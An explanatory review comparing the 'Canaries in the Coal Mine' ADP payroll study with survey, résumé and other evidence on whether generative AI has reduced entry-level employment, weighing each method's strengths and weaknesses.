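# "Canaries in the Coal Mine" compared with other evidence on AI and entry-level employment

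## The 2025 debate over AI and young graduates

Generative AI, software that writes text or computer code on request, came into wide use after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Since 2025, economists and journalists have argued over whether it is already reducing jobs for people starting their careers. The best-known evidence that it is comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records through June 2026 from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. It estimates that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had grown as fast as employment of young people in less exposed work. The three Stanford economists published a first version in August 2025, and days later two Harvard economists reported a similar result from résumé data. Government surveys mostly show little or no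 such gap.

AI's effect on entry-level employment is hard to identify. Employers rarely announce that they left a junior post unfilled because a chatbot could do the work, and young people's job prospects worsen for many other reasons. Researchers therefore look for young workers losing ground in jobs whose tasks a language model can do while holding steady in other jobs, a pattern that AI would produce and a general slump would not. The public debate began with a much cruder comparison.

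### The graduate gap

In April 2025 the journalist Derek Thompson published *Something Alarming Is Happening to the Job Market* in The Atlantic. He cited Federal Reserve Bank of New York data showing an unusually high unemployment rate of 5.8% among people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree. For decades, young graduates had nearly always had a lower unemployment rate than the labor force as a whole, since they are cheap to hire and freshly educated. Thompson noted that their rate was now worse relative to the overall rate than in any earlier month on record.

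Thompson offered three explanations and thought each "might be a little bit true". First, the market for young workers may never have recovered from the pandemic, or even from the Great Recession, and higher interest rates then hit white-collar industries hard, especially technology. Second, college may pay off less than it did. The lifetime earnings gap between college and high-school graduates stopped widening around 2010, and the share of job postings that ask for a degree has fallen. Third, AI may have begun to do young graduates' work. The Harvard economist David Deming told him that reading, synthesizing information and producing reports is just what young graduates have done in white-collar firms.

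Thompson called the graduate market a yellow light, but he was tentative about AI's role. He raised three objections to a "strong interpretation" of the gap, in which firms were replacing young workers with AI. Productivity had not surged, a New York Fed survey of firms had found that AI had a negligible effect on hiring, and LinkedIn's chief economist saw no clear evidence of displacement yet.

In August 2025, Thompson's *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People* recounted some of the less careful claims. The New York Times had written that for some graduates the AI job apocalypse might already have arrived, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had forecast that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Oxford Economics' more measured *Educated but unemployed, a rising reality for US college grads* (2025) attributed most of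 the rise in graduate unemployment to a shift in technology hiring while the supply of graduates grew, and also reported signs that AI was displacing entry-level positions.

Recent graduates lost their unemployment advantage over the average worker more than three years before ChatGPT was released. *New U.S. college grads now have higher unemployment than the average worker* (Olson, 2026) traces a twelve-month average back to 1990. Graduates' unemployment rate was about 2.7 percentage points below the overall rate in 2010, equal to it in February 2019, and a record 1.4 points above it by 2026. AI could have contributed to the widening since ChatGPT's release, but something else must have caused the earlier change. Most of the decline in graduates' advantage over young people without degrees also came before ChatGPT. According to InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment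 advantage?*, that advantage shrank from 3.8 points in 2006 to 2.4 in 2019 and 1.9 in the first half of 2025.

A second New York Fed chart, which showed graduate unemployment by college major, also went viral, and people often confuse the two. It put unemployment among recent computer engineering graduates at 7.5%, which many readers took as evidence against technical degrees. Connor O'Brien responded in the Economic Innovation Group's *A viral chart on recent graduate unemployment is misleading*. The chart used the 2023 American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual household survey, but few of its respondents are recent graduates in any one major. O'Brien calculated 95% confidence intervals of 4% to 11% for computer engineering and zero to 13% for public policy. He also found that 90% of young computer and information science graduates were employed in 2023, a slightly smaller share than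 in 2022 but well above the share in the decade before the pandemic. His objection to the chart of majors is good, but it does not apply to Thompson's gap, which pools all graduates. Data from 2023 could also reveal little about AI's effect in 2025.

### Looking for AI in the exposed jobs

A better test needs a way to tell which jobs AI could affect. Economists use a score called AI exposure, which measures how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could do or speed up. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) explains how several of these scores work. For one of them, by Tyna Eloundou and three co-authors, human raters or the model GPT-4 rate each of an occupation's tasks. A task counts fully if a language model alone would halve the time it takes, and counts half if the model would need extra software or image tools to do that. The score is the total divided by the number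 of tasks. An occupation with 20 tasks, of which six count fully and four count half, would score (6 + 0.5 × 4) / 20 = 0.4. Researchers then often rank occupations by score and divide them into five equal groups, called exposure quintiles, with the fifth being the most exposed.

An exposure score doesn't show whether anyone in the occupation uses AI, or whether AI would replace workers or make them more productive. Researchers disagree about how closely exposure tracks use. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* reports little correlation between exposure and use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, though coding dominates Claude's traffic. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, cites a study that found a very high correlation between the Eloundou scores and use of Microsoft's Copilot.

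By the summer of 2025 several analysts had looked for the pattern, and most had not found it. In July the Financial Times published "Is AI killing graduate jobs?" According to Slashdot's summary, *Graduate Job Postings Plummet, But AI May Not Be the Primary Culprit*, postings for entry-level jobs requiring a degree had fallen by nearly two-thirds in Britain and 43% in the United States since ChatGPT's launch. But the British decline was 65% in software development, 77% in human resources and 55% in civil engineering, which one would not expect if AI were determining which jobs were cut. US government data also showed no clear relationship between an occupation's exposure to AI and its loss of young workers.

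Eckhardt and Goldschlag, also at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, made the most thorough attempt. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points in the quintile most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points in the least exposed. Exposed workers were not leaving the labor force or moving from their occupations to less exposed ones. Among young workers and recent graduates, unemployment rose slightly whether or not their jobs were exposed. When they repeated the analysis with five exposure measures, only two showed a statistical difference, with unemployment rising by an extra 0.2 points among the most exposed on one measure and 0.3 on the other.

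Eckhardt and Goldschlag joked that since both of those measures use language models to do the scoring, perhaps AI was telling them that AI raises unemployment. But a score built around language models might be a better instrument than the measure in their main text, which dates from 2021, before ChatGPT, and covers AI applications in general. However, human raters also produced a version of the Eloundou scores, and that version showed no difference. Both effects are also small. Eckhardt and Goldschlag warned that exposed workers are better educated and better paid than others, so even a clear divergence would not have shown that AI was the cause.

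Bharat Chandar, one of the three economists who wrote the ADP paper, had reached a similar conclusion on his own a couple of months before it appeared. In the interview with Thompson, he said he had found no major disruption across the whole economy in the jobs most exposed to AI.

### What surveys, payrolls and résumés can show

Chandar's study and Eckhardt and Goldschlag's both use the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey used to calculate the official unemployment rate. The CPS has the great advantage of representing the whole country, including people without jobs, but its small sample is a weakness.

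A monthly survey may include too few young workers in a given occupation to detect a real fall in employment. Suppose interviewers reach 4,000 working people aged 22 to 25 in a month. Ozimek and Goldschlag found that customer service representatives made up 2.7% of employed people that age between 2018 and 2021, so about 108 of the 4,000 would hold that job. Chance alone can move a count of 108 by about 20 in either direction, or 19%, so a real fall of 13%, the figure in the first ADP paper, would be hard to distinguish from chance variation. Data entry clerks, at 0.2%, would number about eight.

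Pooling the highly exposed occupations reduces the margin of error. If a fifth of the 4,000 worked in them, the margin would shrink to about 7%, and averaging over many months would shrink it further. The null results for exposed workers as a group therefore make a large effect on that group unlikely, but they are very little evidence about 23-year-old programmers. Unemployment rates have a further problem. The survey classifies jobless people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked has no exposure score.

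ADP's payroll records avoid the problem of small samples because they cover millions of workers every month. They also identify the employer, so researchers can compare more and less exposed jobs within the same firm. But they cover only firms that buy ADP's services, and they don't show whether someone who leaves the payroll is looking for work, in graduate school or employed by a firm that uses another provider. Researchers need a partnership with ADP to access the records, so outsiders cannot check the work. Chandar himself argues for better public data, though he doubts that a fuller sample would change the conclusions much.

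Résumés show where people have worked, and researchers can match them to each firm's job advertisements. This lets them compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that have not, which they cannot do with exposure scores alone. But job advertisements are a rough guide to adoption. Chandar thinks they miss a meaningful share of firms' AI use, and a firm whose staff quietly use chatbots may never advertise for anyone to install them.

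### Thompson changes his mind, twice

By August 2025 Thompson considered the debate "well and truly settled" against the AI explanation. He then received the ADP paper and interviewed Brynjolfsson and Chandar, asking why they had found an effect when others, including Chandar, had not. Chandar attributed the difference to sample size. He said his earlier result for the whole economy still stood, but the CPS had never been precise enough to test for an effect on young workers in particular occupations. Brynjolfsson told Thompson that the paper was "not a causal test", because nobody had assigned AI to some firms and withheld it from others. Thompson moved back towards his first instinct and called the paper the most compelling evidence so far.

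A report from Yale's Budget Lab that autumn showed that a survey can still rule out some effects of AI. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder and their colleagues released it on October 1, about five weeks after the ADP paper (Datamation, 2025). They found that the mix of occupations had changed slightly faster in the 33 months since ChatGPT's launch than in the early years of the computer and the internet, but that the shift had begun before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had barely moved. Writing for Brookings, they said that their method could miss a small disruption but would detect a very large one. They did not present the report as a rebuttal of the ADP paper, and they called their findings consistent with the evidence that AI may be hurting early-career workers.

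In April 2026 Thompson (2026), in *The Job Market for Young People Is Brutal*, said his view on whether AI was hurting young workers' job prospects had gone from yes to no, back to yes, and then to no again, which he called "clear as mud." His guest, Rogé Karma, had argued the skeptical side that month in The Atlantic's *Young People Are Falling Behind, but Not Because of AI*. Karma relied on Ozimek and Goldschlag, who had found a flaw in using unemployment rates to compare graduates with non-graduates. The unemployment rate counts only people looking for work, and young adults without degrees had been disproportionately likely to stop looking. That lowered their unemployment rate and made graduates look worse by comparison. The share of all 22-to-25-year-olds with a job had fallen in both groups since 2023, slightly more among those without degrees. Karma also cited the economist Ernie Tedeschi's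 finding that unemployment among young workers had risen most in the occupations least exposed to AI. Karma blamed a general freeze in hiring.

This seriously weakens the graduate gap as evidence about AI. It weakens the ADP result much less, and Karma's article does not discuss that result. The ADP economists compared young workers in different occupations, regardless of education, and Chandar reports that exposed and unexposed jobs also diverged among workers without degrees. Ozimek and Goldschlag would reply that call center and data entry jobs together employ under 3% of young workers, too few to weaken the whole youth labor market. That seems right, and it is compatible with a real decline in those jobs.

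Much of the skeptical case comes from O'Brien, Eckhardt, Goldschlag and Ozimek, who all published through the Economic Innovation Group. But others working on different questions have reached similar conclusions. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the CPS to examine June, July and August 2026, when they thought AI use might finally be widespread enough for its effects to be detectable. Recent graduates' unemployment did not spike compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The result was the same when they included people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers, but it did find suggestive evidence that hiring of younger ones had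 slowed.

The press stayed divided. The Economist's *Is AI putting graduates out of work already?* (2026) concluded in May that AI may be harming some graduates' prospects. Burgess (2026) reported in *Young people should be optimistic about AI* that by September the same magazine estimated AI had created about a million American jobs and destroyed about 200,000. A net gain for the workforce can coexist with losses among beginners. In 2025 Thompson had quoted Deming's reasoning for the AI explanation, but Deming told Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, that he was unconvinced because junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson told her that AI was part of the explanation.

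Gaines gave the New York Fed's unemployment rate for recent graduates as 5.7% in June 2026, against 4.1% for all workers. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026), from the news site FingerLakes1.com, reports that the graduate rate fell to 5.2% in the third quarter, the lowest in more than a year. The official national rate was 4.2% in September, according to SparkyData's *Most of New York City's recent unemployment gap* (2026). That would put the gap at about one point, although the two series are not exactly comparable. The graduate rate has also swung before, with Money (2025) reporting 4.8% for June 2025, soon after Thompson's alarming 5.8%. Because the rate covers graduates in every occupation, it is not enough to determine whether the occupations exposed to AI are losing young workers.

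## What the ADP payroll records show

ADP's client firms employ over 26 million people in the United States. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use a subset of the company's anonymized records, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They keep only firms with records for every month from January 2021 through June 2026, since otherwise a large employer switching to ADP would look like a hiring boom. A smaller panel of firms goes back to January 2018 and shows how the same occupations were doing long before ChatGPT.

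ADP sorts its clients' job titles into more than 7,000 standard ones and gives each a government occupation code. The economists use these codes to match occupations to their Eloundou exposure scores, then divide the occupations into quintiles by exposure. The quintiles have equal numbers of occupations but not of workers. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly extension of the study, 38.3% of the workers in its sample were in the most exposed quintile in November 2022 and 6.4% were in the least exposed. Dishwashers and construction laborers are in the lowest quintile, registered nurses and truck drivers in the middle one, and software developers and customer service representatives in the highest.

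The economists compare people of the same age in more and less exposed occupations, and repeat the comparison for each older age group. If demand for software collapsed, employment should fall among experienced programmers as well as beginners, so a gap that appears only among the young needs another explanation. Older workers are an imperfect comparison, though, because a hiring freeze without layoffs also hurts beginners most.

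Compared with the US economy, the sample has too many large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, too few shops, hotels and restaurants, and hardly any firms with fewer than ten employees. It also has a larger share of workers in exposed occupations than the government's household surveys do. Following only firms that survive and stay with ADP makes the sample even less representative. Employment in this panel grew 6.3% between November 2022 and June 2026, while official payroll employment grew 3.1%. When the economists let firms enter and leave the sample, total employment fell 3.7%, but the pattern among young workers was similar. Even that wider sample would probably miss many young programmers who joined a startup instead of an established company.

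ADP also supports the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, through the lab's corporate affiliate program and by sponsoring an unrelated research project. ADP may review the paper to prevent the release of confidential information, but this right doesn't extend to the conclusions. The payroll records are private, but anyone can download the occupation-level results behind the charts.

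### The 19% shortfall

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two quintiles of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

The 19% shortfall reflects both an 11% fall in employment in the exposed occupations and 10% growth in the less exposed ones. Nearly half of the gap comes from that growth. The shortfall would measure AI's effect only if employment in the exposed occupations would otherwise have grown by 10% too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that, and they present their findings as descriptive facts.

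Total employment among young workers stagnated, falling 1.9%. The two most exposed quintiles employed about 57% of young workers in November 2022, so an 11% decline in those quintiles reduced the age group's total employment by about 6 percentage points. Growth in less exposed work added back a little over 4 points. Employment grew in every older age group, with the largest increase, 11%, among workers aged 35 to 40.

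Employment of experienced workers, aged 35 to 49, rose by about 10% in the two most exposed quintiles of occupations. In the panel that begins in 2018, employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the most exposed quintile than in the least exposed for 22-to-25-year-olds, 5 points lower for those aged 26 to 30, and practically the same for those aged 35 to 40.

The decline among the youngest workers is also fairly widespread. Their employment rose in about 60% of the least exposed occupations but in only about 30% of the most exposed ones. Leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the estimate, so programmers alone can't account for the decline.

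The payroll records do not show economy-wide displacement. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed quintile grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, 22-to-25-year-olds made up only 7.4% of workers in its sample in November 2022, so even a steep decline among them would have little effect on total employment. Chandar could therefore stand by his earlier economy-wide result.

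### Fewer hires

An age group's employment in an occupation can fall because more people leave or because fewer arrive. Everyone leaves the 22-to-25 group on turning 26, so employers have to keep hiring to hold its size steady. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated annual hiring and separation rates, where separations include both quitting and being let go. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at all ages and all levels of exposure. Among young workers, separations fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones, whereas a smaller drop would be expected if firms were replacing their junior staff with software. The employment gap between these occupations comes from hiring, which fell further for young workers in the exposed ones. The rates at which workers aged out of the group or switched between exposure quintiles didn't change much.

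If AI is responsible, it is mostly keeping people from getting these jobs. That would make the damage hard to see in unemployment rates by occupation, which leave out people who have never worked. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study that found suggestive signs of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

Even without AI, a general hiring freeze could produce some of the same pattern. Exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more of the people who do them enter the labor market at 22 or later. A freeze would therefore cut off more 22-to-25-year-olds in exposed work than in other work. "Canaries in the Coal Mine" responds that a similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds, where entry patterns differ less between exposed and unexposed work. This is a reasonable answer, although the sample of 18-to-21-year-olds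 is smaller and its employment figures fluctuate more.

### Where people hand the work to AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the Anthropic Economic Index to separate jobs that AI would take over from jobs that it would make easier. The index matches conversations with the chatbot Claude to the tasks of different occupations, and Claude itself classifies the conversations as automation or complementary use. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task or just passes back feedback until the result works. It counts as complementary use if the user learns something, refines work together with Claude or asks it to check a result.

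The table shows how employment growth between November 2022 and June 2026 varied with each kind of use. The economists included automation, complementary use and overall use in the same regression, so each figure is for one kind of use with the other two held constant. The unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how far occupations typically are from the average.

| Age | Change per standard deviation of automation | Change per standard deviation of complementary use |
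|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8%* | +1.6% |
| 26–30 | −3.6%* | +1.0% |
| 31–34 | −1.7% | +1.4% |
| 35–40 | −1.4% | +0.4% |
| 41–49 | −0.8% | +2.4%* |
| 50 and over | −0.6% | +1.5% |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

Among the youngest workers, employment growth was about 10 points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher in automation. This estimate uses Claude conversations that Anthropic released in March 2025. With later releases, from September 2025 to April 2026, the estimate is 8.4 points. Complementary use has no clear relationship with young people's employment in either set of data, and it is associated with slightly faster employment growth for workers over 40.

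Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this age pattern their most direct evidence on mechanism. A general downturn in office work would be unlikely to vary with how people use a chatbot, or to spare older workers in the same occupations.

This evidence is limited because the index covers only one chatbot, Claude, and records the tasks people bring to it, not their occupations. If a shop owner uses Claude to do the accounts, the index counts that as bookkeeping. That could be a case of AI replacing a bookkeeper, but it is little evidence of whether firms that employ bookkeepers are doing the same. Tasks that people can hand over entirely to a chatbot may also be the easiest to send abroad or to cut in a slow year.

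ADP anonymizes its client firms, so the economists can't check which of them use AI. As a rough substitute, they grouped states by Claude use relative to the size of the labor force. Employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in those with the lightest use. This fits the AI explanation, but states with heavy Claude use probably differ in other ways that affect hiring.

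### Book learning and experience

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may hurt beginners and spare older workers because the two groups rely on different kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge is what people can write down and teach from a textbook, such as accounting rules or the syntax of a programming language. Tacit knowledge, such as knowing which client complaints to take seriously, comes from practice and mentorship. Language models learn from text, so they should be better at replacing codified knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer.

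The economists scored occupations on codified and tacit knowledge. Required education and subjects such as mathematics and law raise an occupation's codified score, while required experience, on-the-job training and activities such as coaching others raise its tacit score. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations with more codified knowledge, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations with more tacit knowledge.

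The result for experienced workers is more robust than the one for beginners, which is no longer statistically significant once the economists account for the share of college graduates in each occupation. This is unsurprising because required education is part of the codified score, but it means the test can't separate a problem with codified knowledge from some other problem in graduate jobs.

### Little change in pay

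When employers want fewer workers of some kind, pay would normally fall along with employment. In ADP's records, however, base salaries grew at about the same rate in more and less exposed occupations, at every age. This average could be misleading, because if firms hire fewer beginners, the workers who remain will have been there longer and earn more. "Canaries in the Coal Mine" therefore also looks separately at people who stayed at the same firm and at new hires. Pay for those who stayed grew somewhat more slowly in more exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young hires had no obvious relationship with exposure.

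Salaries may be slow to adjust, or AI may push pay in both directions. If it takes over the easier parts of a job, the remaining work requires more expertise and may pay better, but if it takes over the expert parts, pay may fall. The records also leave out bonuses, commissions and equity, which matter most in the well-paid occupations that are highly exposed to AI. A firm could have cut those without the cuts appearing in the data.

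### From 13% to 19%

The first version of "Canaries in the Coal Mine", from August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline in employment for young workers in the most exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised this headline estimate to 16% in November 2025, using data through September, and to 19% in the August 2026 version. Someone following the news could easily conclude that the decline had grown by half in a year.

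But the 13% and 16% were within-firm estimates, so they aren't directly comparable with the 19%, which comes from the simpler comparison above. On that measure, the shortfall was already 15% in July 2025, the last month of data in the first version, and it rose to 19% over the next eleven months.

A within-firm estimate compares more and less exposed jobs in the same firm in the same month. If an insurer halves its hiring because interest rates have risen, the cut affects its young claims clerks and young maintenance workers alike, so the comparison cancels it out and measures only how much worse the clerks did. This was a major argument for the first version's findings, because it ruled out the possibility that young people in exposed jobs happened to work for struggling firms.

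The evidence for a within-firm decline in employment among young workers in the most exposed occupations is much weaker in the August 2026 version of "Canaries in the Coal Mine." For that version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved the table that matches ADP's occupation codes to the exposure scores, and began filling in missing codes from the same worker's earlier or later job titles. When they reran the comparison with the original rules for which firms to include, the estimated decline for young workers in the most exposed quintile shrank from 11.7 log points to 5.3. The p-value, which is the probability of an estimate at least that far from zero if there were no real effect, rose from 0.02 to 0.26. In the fourth quintile, the estimated decline grew from 10.5 log points to 12.8.

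These coefficients measure something different from the published 13%, so they don't mean that the headline estimate fell from 13% to 5%. The new estimate's p-value of 0.26 implies a 95% confidence interval running from a decline of around 15 log points to a rise of around 4. That range includes the old estimate, so the new one doesn't show that the effect is zero. If AI were driving the decline, one would expect the most exposed occupations to do at least as badly as the next group, but in the corrected estimates they do less badly. The corrected estimates are fairly good evidence that employment of young workers in moderately to highly exposed jobs fell in relative terms within firms, but poor evidence that the losses rise steadily with exposure.

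In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a 2026 summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen write that the within-firm estimates still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. They say this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused and how far the pattern extends beyond the ADP sample.

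"Canaries in the Coal Mine" prefers the simpler measure because it "requires no modeling choices." That is a little too strong, because ADP has no job title for about 30% of the workers in the sample, and how the economists fill the gaps affects the size of the decline. With their preferred method, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile is 12% below its November 2022 level. If they leave the gaps unfilled, it is 8% below. The simpler measure also lacks the protection against firm-level shocks that made the first version persuasive.

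The timing has also become less clear. In a February 2026 update, the three economists found that with their broadest set of controls, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says the earlier declines are likely due to causes other than AI. This partly answers David Deming's objection that junior hiring began to fall before ChatGPT's release, since AI could explain the later part of the decline without explaining all of it. It also means the 19% figure, which is measured from November 2022, probably includes some losses that AI didn't cause.

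### The monthly readings

The Stanford lab and ADP Research now publish monthly figures on the Canaries Dashboard, which covered 25,000 firms at launch. Its headline figures compare employment with a year earlier rather than with November 2022, so they measure how fast the exposed occupations are shrinking and can't be compared with the 19%.

Nela Richardson reported in *Canaries Dashboard* that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year before. Her next *Canaries Dashboard* report put the decline at 3% in July, the 34th month in a row with a year-over-year decline. Employment of young workers in the least exposed jobs was flat in both months. The decline was smaller in July, but one month is too little to establish a change in the trend.

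In the July figures, employment of workers aged 26 to 30 fell 2.1% in highly exposed jobs and rose 1.8% in the least exposed. This 3.9-point gap is wider than the 3-point gap among the youngest workers. One would expect a gap like this as the people whom firms didn't hire at 23 or 24 reach their late twenties, although firms could also be cutting back on slightly more experienced staff.

The dashboard also breaks the figures down by sex. Young women are more likely than young men to work in the most exposed occupations, and since ChatGPT's release their employment in those occupations has shrunk by 4.5% a year, compared with 2.5% for young men. But women have also done worse in the least exposed occupations. Over a recent twelve-month period, employment in the most exposed quintile fell 5.4% for young women and 3.1% for young men, while in the least exposed quintile it fell 3.6% for young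 women and rose 1.1% for young men. The lab concludes that AI-related differences between men and women come mostly from the occupations they work in.

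## What résumés show about firms that adopted generative AI

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used job advertisements to identify firms that had adopted generative AI, and résumés to track employment there. ADP's records can't show whether the firms hiring fewer beginners are the ones using AI, because its client firms are anonymous. "Seniority-biased" technological change lowers demand for junior workers relative to senior ones.

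In the May 2026 version, junior employment at adopting firms fell about 9% relative to other firms between late 2022 and mid-2024, while senior employment showed no break in trend. Hosseini and Lichtinger's first version, released in August 2025, also dated the change to the first quarter of 2023. They have since downloaded the résumés again to include jobs that people added to their profiles late, and the sample has grown from about 62 million workers to 65 million. The paper now also includes a model of why adoption might hurt junior workers and tests of the model's parts.

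### Identifying the adopting firms

The data come from Revelio Labs, a company that compiles LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. They cover employment at 281,111 US firms from 2015 to March 2025, and nearly 200 million of those firms' advertisements since September 2021. Revelio gives each position one of seven ranks, based on the job itself, the worker's history and the worker's age. Hosseini and Lichtinger call the lowest two ranks junior and the other five senior.

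Older workers can therefore be classed as junior, so a 45-year-old receptionist could count as one. The juniors in the sample had been working for about ten years on average, counting from the first job on their profile, so many of them are well over 25.

To find adopting firms, the economists searched the advertisements for terms such as "ChatGPT" and "large language model", which produced about 603,000 matches. They then used a language model to identify 131,845 of these that were for someone to put generative AI to use in the firm. The 10,433 firms with at least one such advertisement count as adopters. They make up only 3.7% of the firms but account for 16% of employment because they are large.

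As a check, the economists searched the job descriptions on workers' own profiles for AI terms. Between early 2021 and late 2024, the share of descriptions mentioning these terms rose by about 3.5 percentage points at adopting firms and 0.7 points at other firms. So the advertisements seem to identify firms where work with AI was growing. But the search terms include "machine learning", and the newly hired AI specialists would raise the share by themselves, so the check provides little evidence about how junior staff worked.

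### Why juniors might lose out

Experiments usually find that AI helps inexperienced workers more than experts at the same task, which ought to make juniors more attractive to employers. Hosseini and Lichtinger's model explains how demand for them could fall anyway. Tasks run from simple to complex, with juniors doing the simpler ones and seniors the rest. Suppose a law firm adopts AI:

- **Displacement:** AI takes over some junior tasks, such as searching contracts for standard clauses.
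- **Productivity:** Juniors finish their remaining tasks faster, so the firm needs fewer of them for the same amount of work.
- **Reallocation:** With AI's help, juniors can take on some work that seniors used to do, which raises demand for juniors.

The productivity effect is certain to reduce demand for juniors only if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one or less, meaning that the firm can't easily substitute one task for another. The model also holds the firm's output fixed, which excludes the possibility that cheaper legal work brings in more clients and more hiring. And it assumes that AI automates only junior tasks, so it is more useful for explaining how a decline could happen than for predicting one.

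To test for displacement, the economists used a language model to match 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks, and compared how often each task appeared before and after ChatGPT's release. At firms that adopted generative AI, tasks more exposed to AI became rarer in junior advertisements, relative to the same tasks at other firms. The extra decline was about 4 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure, and was significant only at the 10% level. Senior advertisements showed no such decline. These results are weak evidence of displacement.

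The economists found no sign of reallocation. Tasks that had mostly appeared in senior advertisements did not become more common in junior ones. But these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a shift as large as the displacement effect. The paper relies on the earlier experiments for the productivity effect.

### Four ways of measuring the decline

The basic method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in one group with the change in another. If junior employment fell 3% at adopting firms and grew 6% at the others, the difference would be about 9 percentage points. That difference measures the effect of adoption only if the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths. Economists therefore check for a pre-trend, a difference in trends that existed before the supposed cause. Hosseini and Lichtinger found none for juniors between 2015 and 2022. From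 the first quarter of 2023, junior employment at adopting firms fell relative to other firms, and after six quarters the relative decline was about 9%.

A second analysis compares juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter. Like the within-firm estimates in the ADP study, it cancels out shocks to the whole firm. It also controls for industry trends that affect juniors and seniors differently. The decline is again about 9%. Trouble at a firm could explain this result only if it mainly affected juniors.

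The economists then compared junior jobs with high and low exposure to AI, using the same Eloundou scores as the ADP study. Between late 2022 and early 2025, employment in high-exposure jobs relative to low-exposure jobs fell by about 7 log points (roughly 7 percent) at adopting firms compared with other firms. Among seniors, employment in high-exposure jobs kept rising relative to low-exposure jobs.

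From 2018 until ChatGPT's release, however, exposed junior jobs had been growing faster than unexposed ones at adopting firms, by about 14 log points relative to other firms. The later decline reversed half of that growth. AI could have caused the reversal, but so could the end of a hiring boom. Exposed senior jobs had followed a similar path until 2022 and then kept growing, which is the best evidence against the hiring-boom explanation.

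The last design is an event study, which measures time from each firm's first advertisement for an AI specialist instead of by calendar date. In the eight quarters before the advertisement, junior employment at these firms does not differ significantly from that at other firms. It begins to fall about two quarters afterwards and is down 8% after eight. Because the data end in March 2025, only firms that advertised by March 2023, a small minority of the adopters, can have eight quarters of results.

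### Mostly a fall in hiring

Adopting firms hired about 4.0 fewer juniors per quarter than expected from the trend at other firms. Junior separations also fell, by about 1.1 per quarter, and promotions hardly changed. The decline in junior employment therefore comes from reduced hiring, as in the ADP records.

Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the fall in junior hiring as about 80%, which is much too high for adopting firms. They divide the drop of 4.0 junior hires per quarter by 5.06, which seems to be the average for all firms in the sample. Adopting firms are about five times as large as the others and average 29.9 hires per quarter. About half of those hires are junior, so a drop of 4.0 from roughly 15 is a fall of about 25%. That also fits the 9% decline in junior employment much better.

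### Other reasons adopting firms might have cut back

Adopting firms differ from other firms in ways that could affect junior hiring. They average 546 employees, compared with 108 at other firms, and 24% of adopters are in the information sector, compared with 6% of non-adopters. Many technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, just as interest rates rose.

The controls for industry trends answer part of this objection. Hosseini and Lichtinger also found that adopting firms had not cut junior employment more than other firms after unexpected interest rate increases between 2015 and 2021. That is useful evidence, but rates never rose as steeply in those years as they did in 2022 and 2023. The economists add that in a boom and bust, junior employment at adopting firms would have grown unusually fast beforehand. Employment in the exposed junior jobs did grow that way,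 although total junior employment did not.

Firms may also have turned to AI because fewer juniors were available. But adopting firms posted fewer job advertisements from early 2023, which suggests that they wanted fewer workers. The advertisements aren't classified by rank, so they can't show whether the firms wanted fewer juniors in particular.

Some firms use AI without advertising for a specialist, and the study counts them as non-adopters. Hosseini and Lichtinger argue that this makes their estimates too small, since the comparison group includes firms that AI has also affected. That is right if AI has similar effects at these firms and at the ones that advertise for specialists. But a firm that lets its staff use chatbots may be doing something quite different from one that hires people to redesign its work.

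### Did firms cut hiring in anticipation?

The decline begins within months of ChatGPT's release, which is very early for automation to have replaced much work. Only about 500 of the 10,433 adopting firms had advertised for an AI specialist by the end of 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest the others cut junior hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon.

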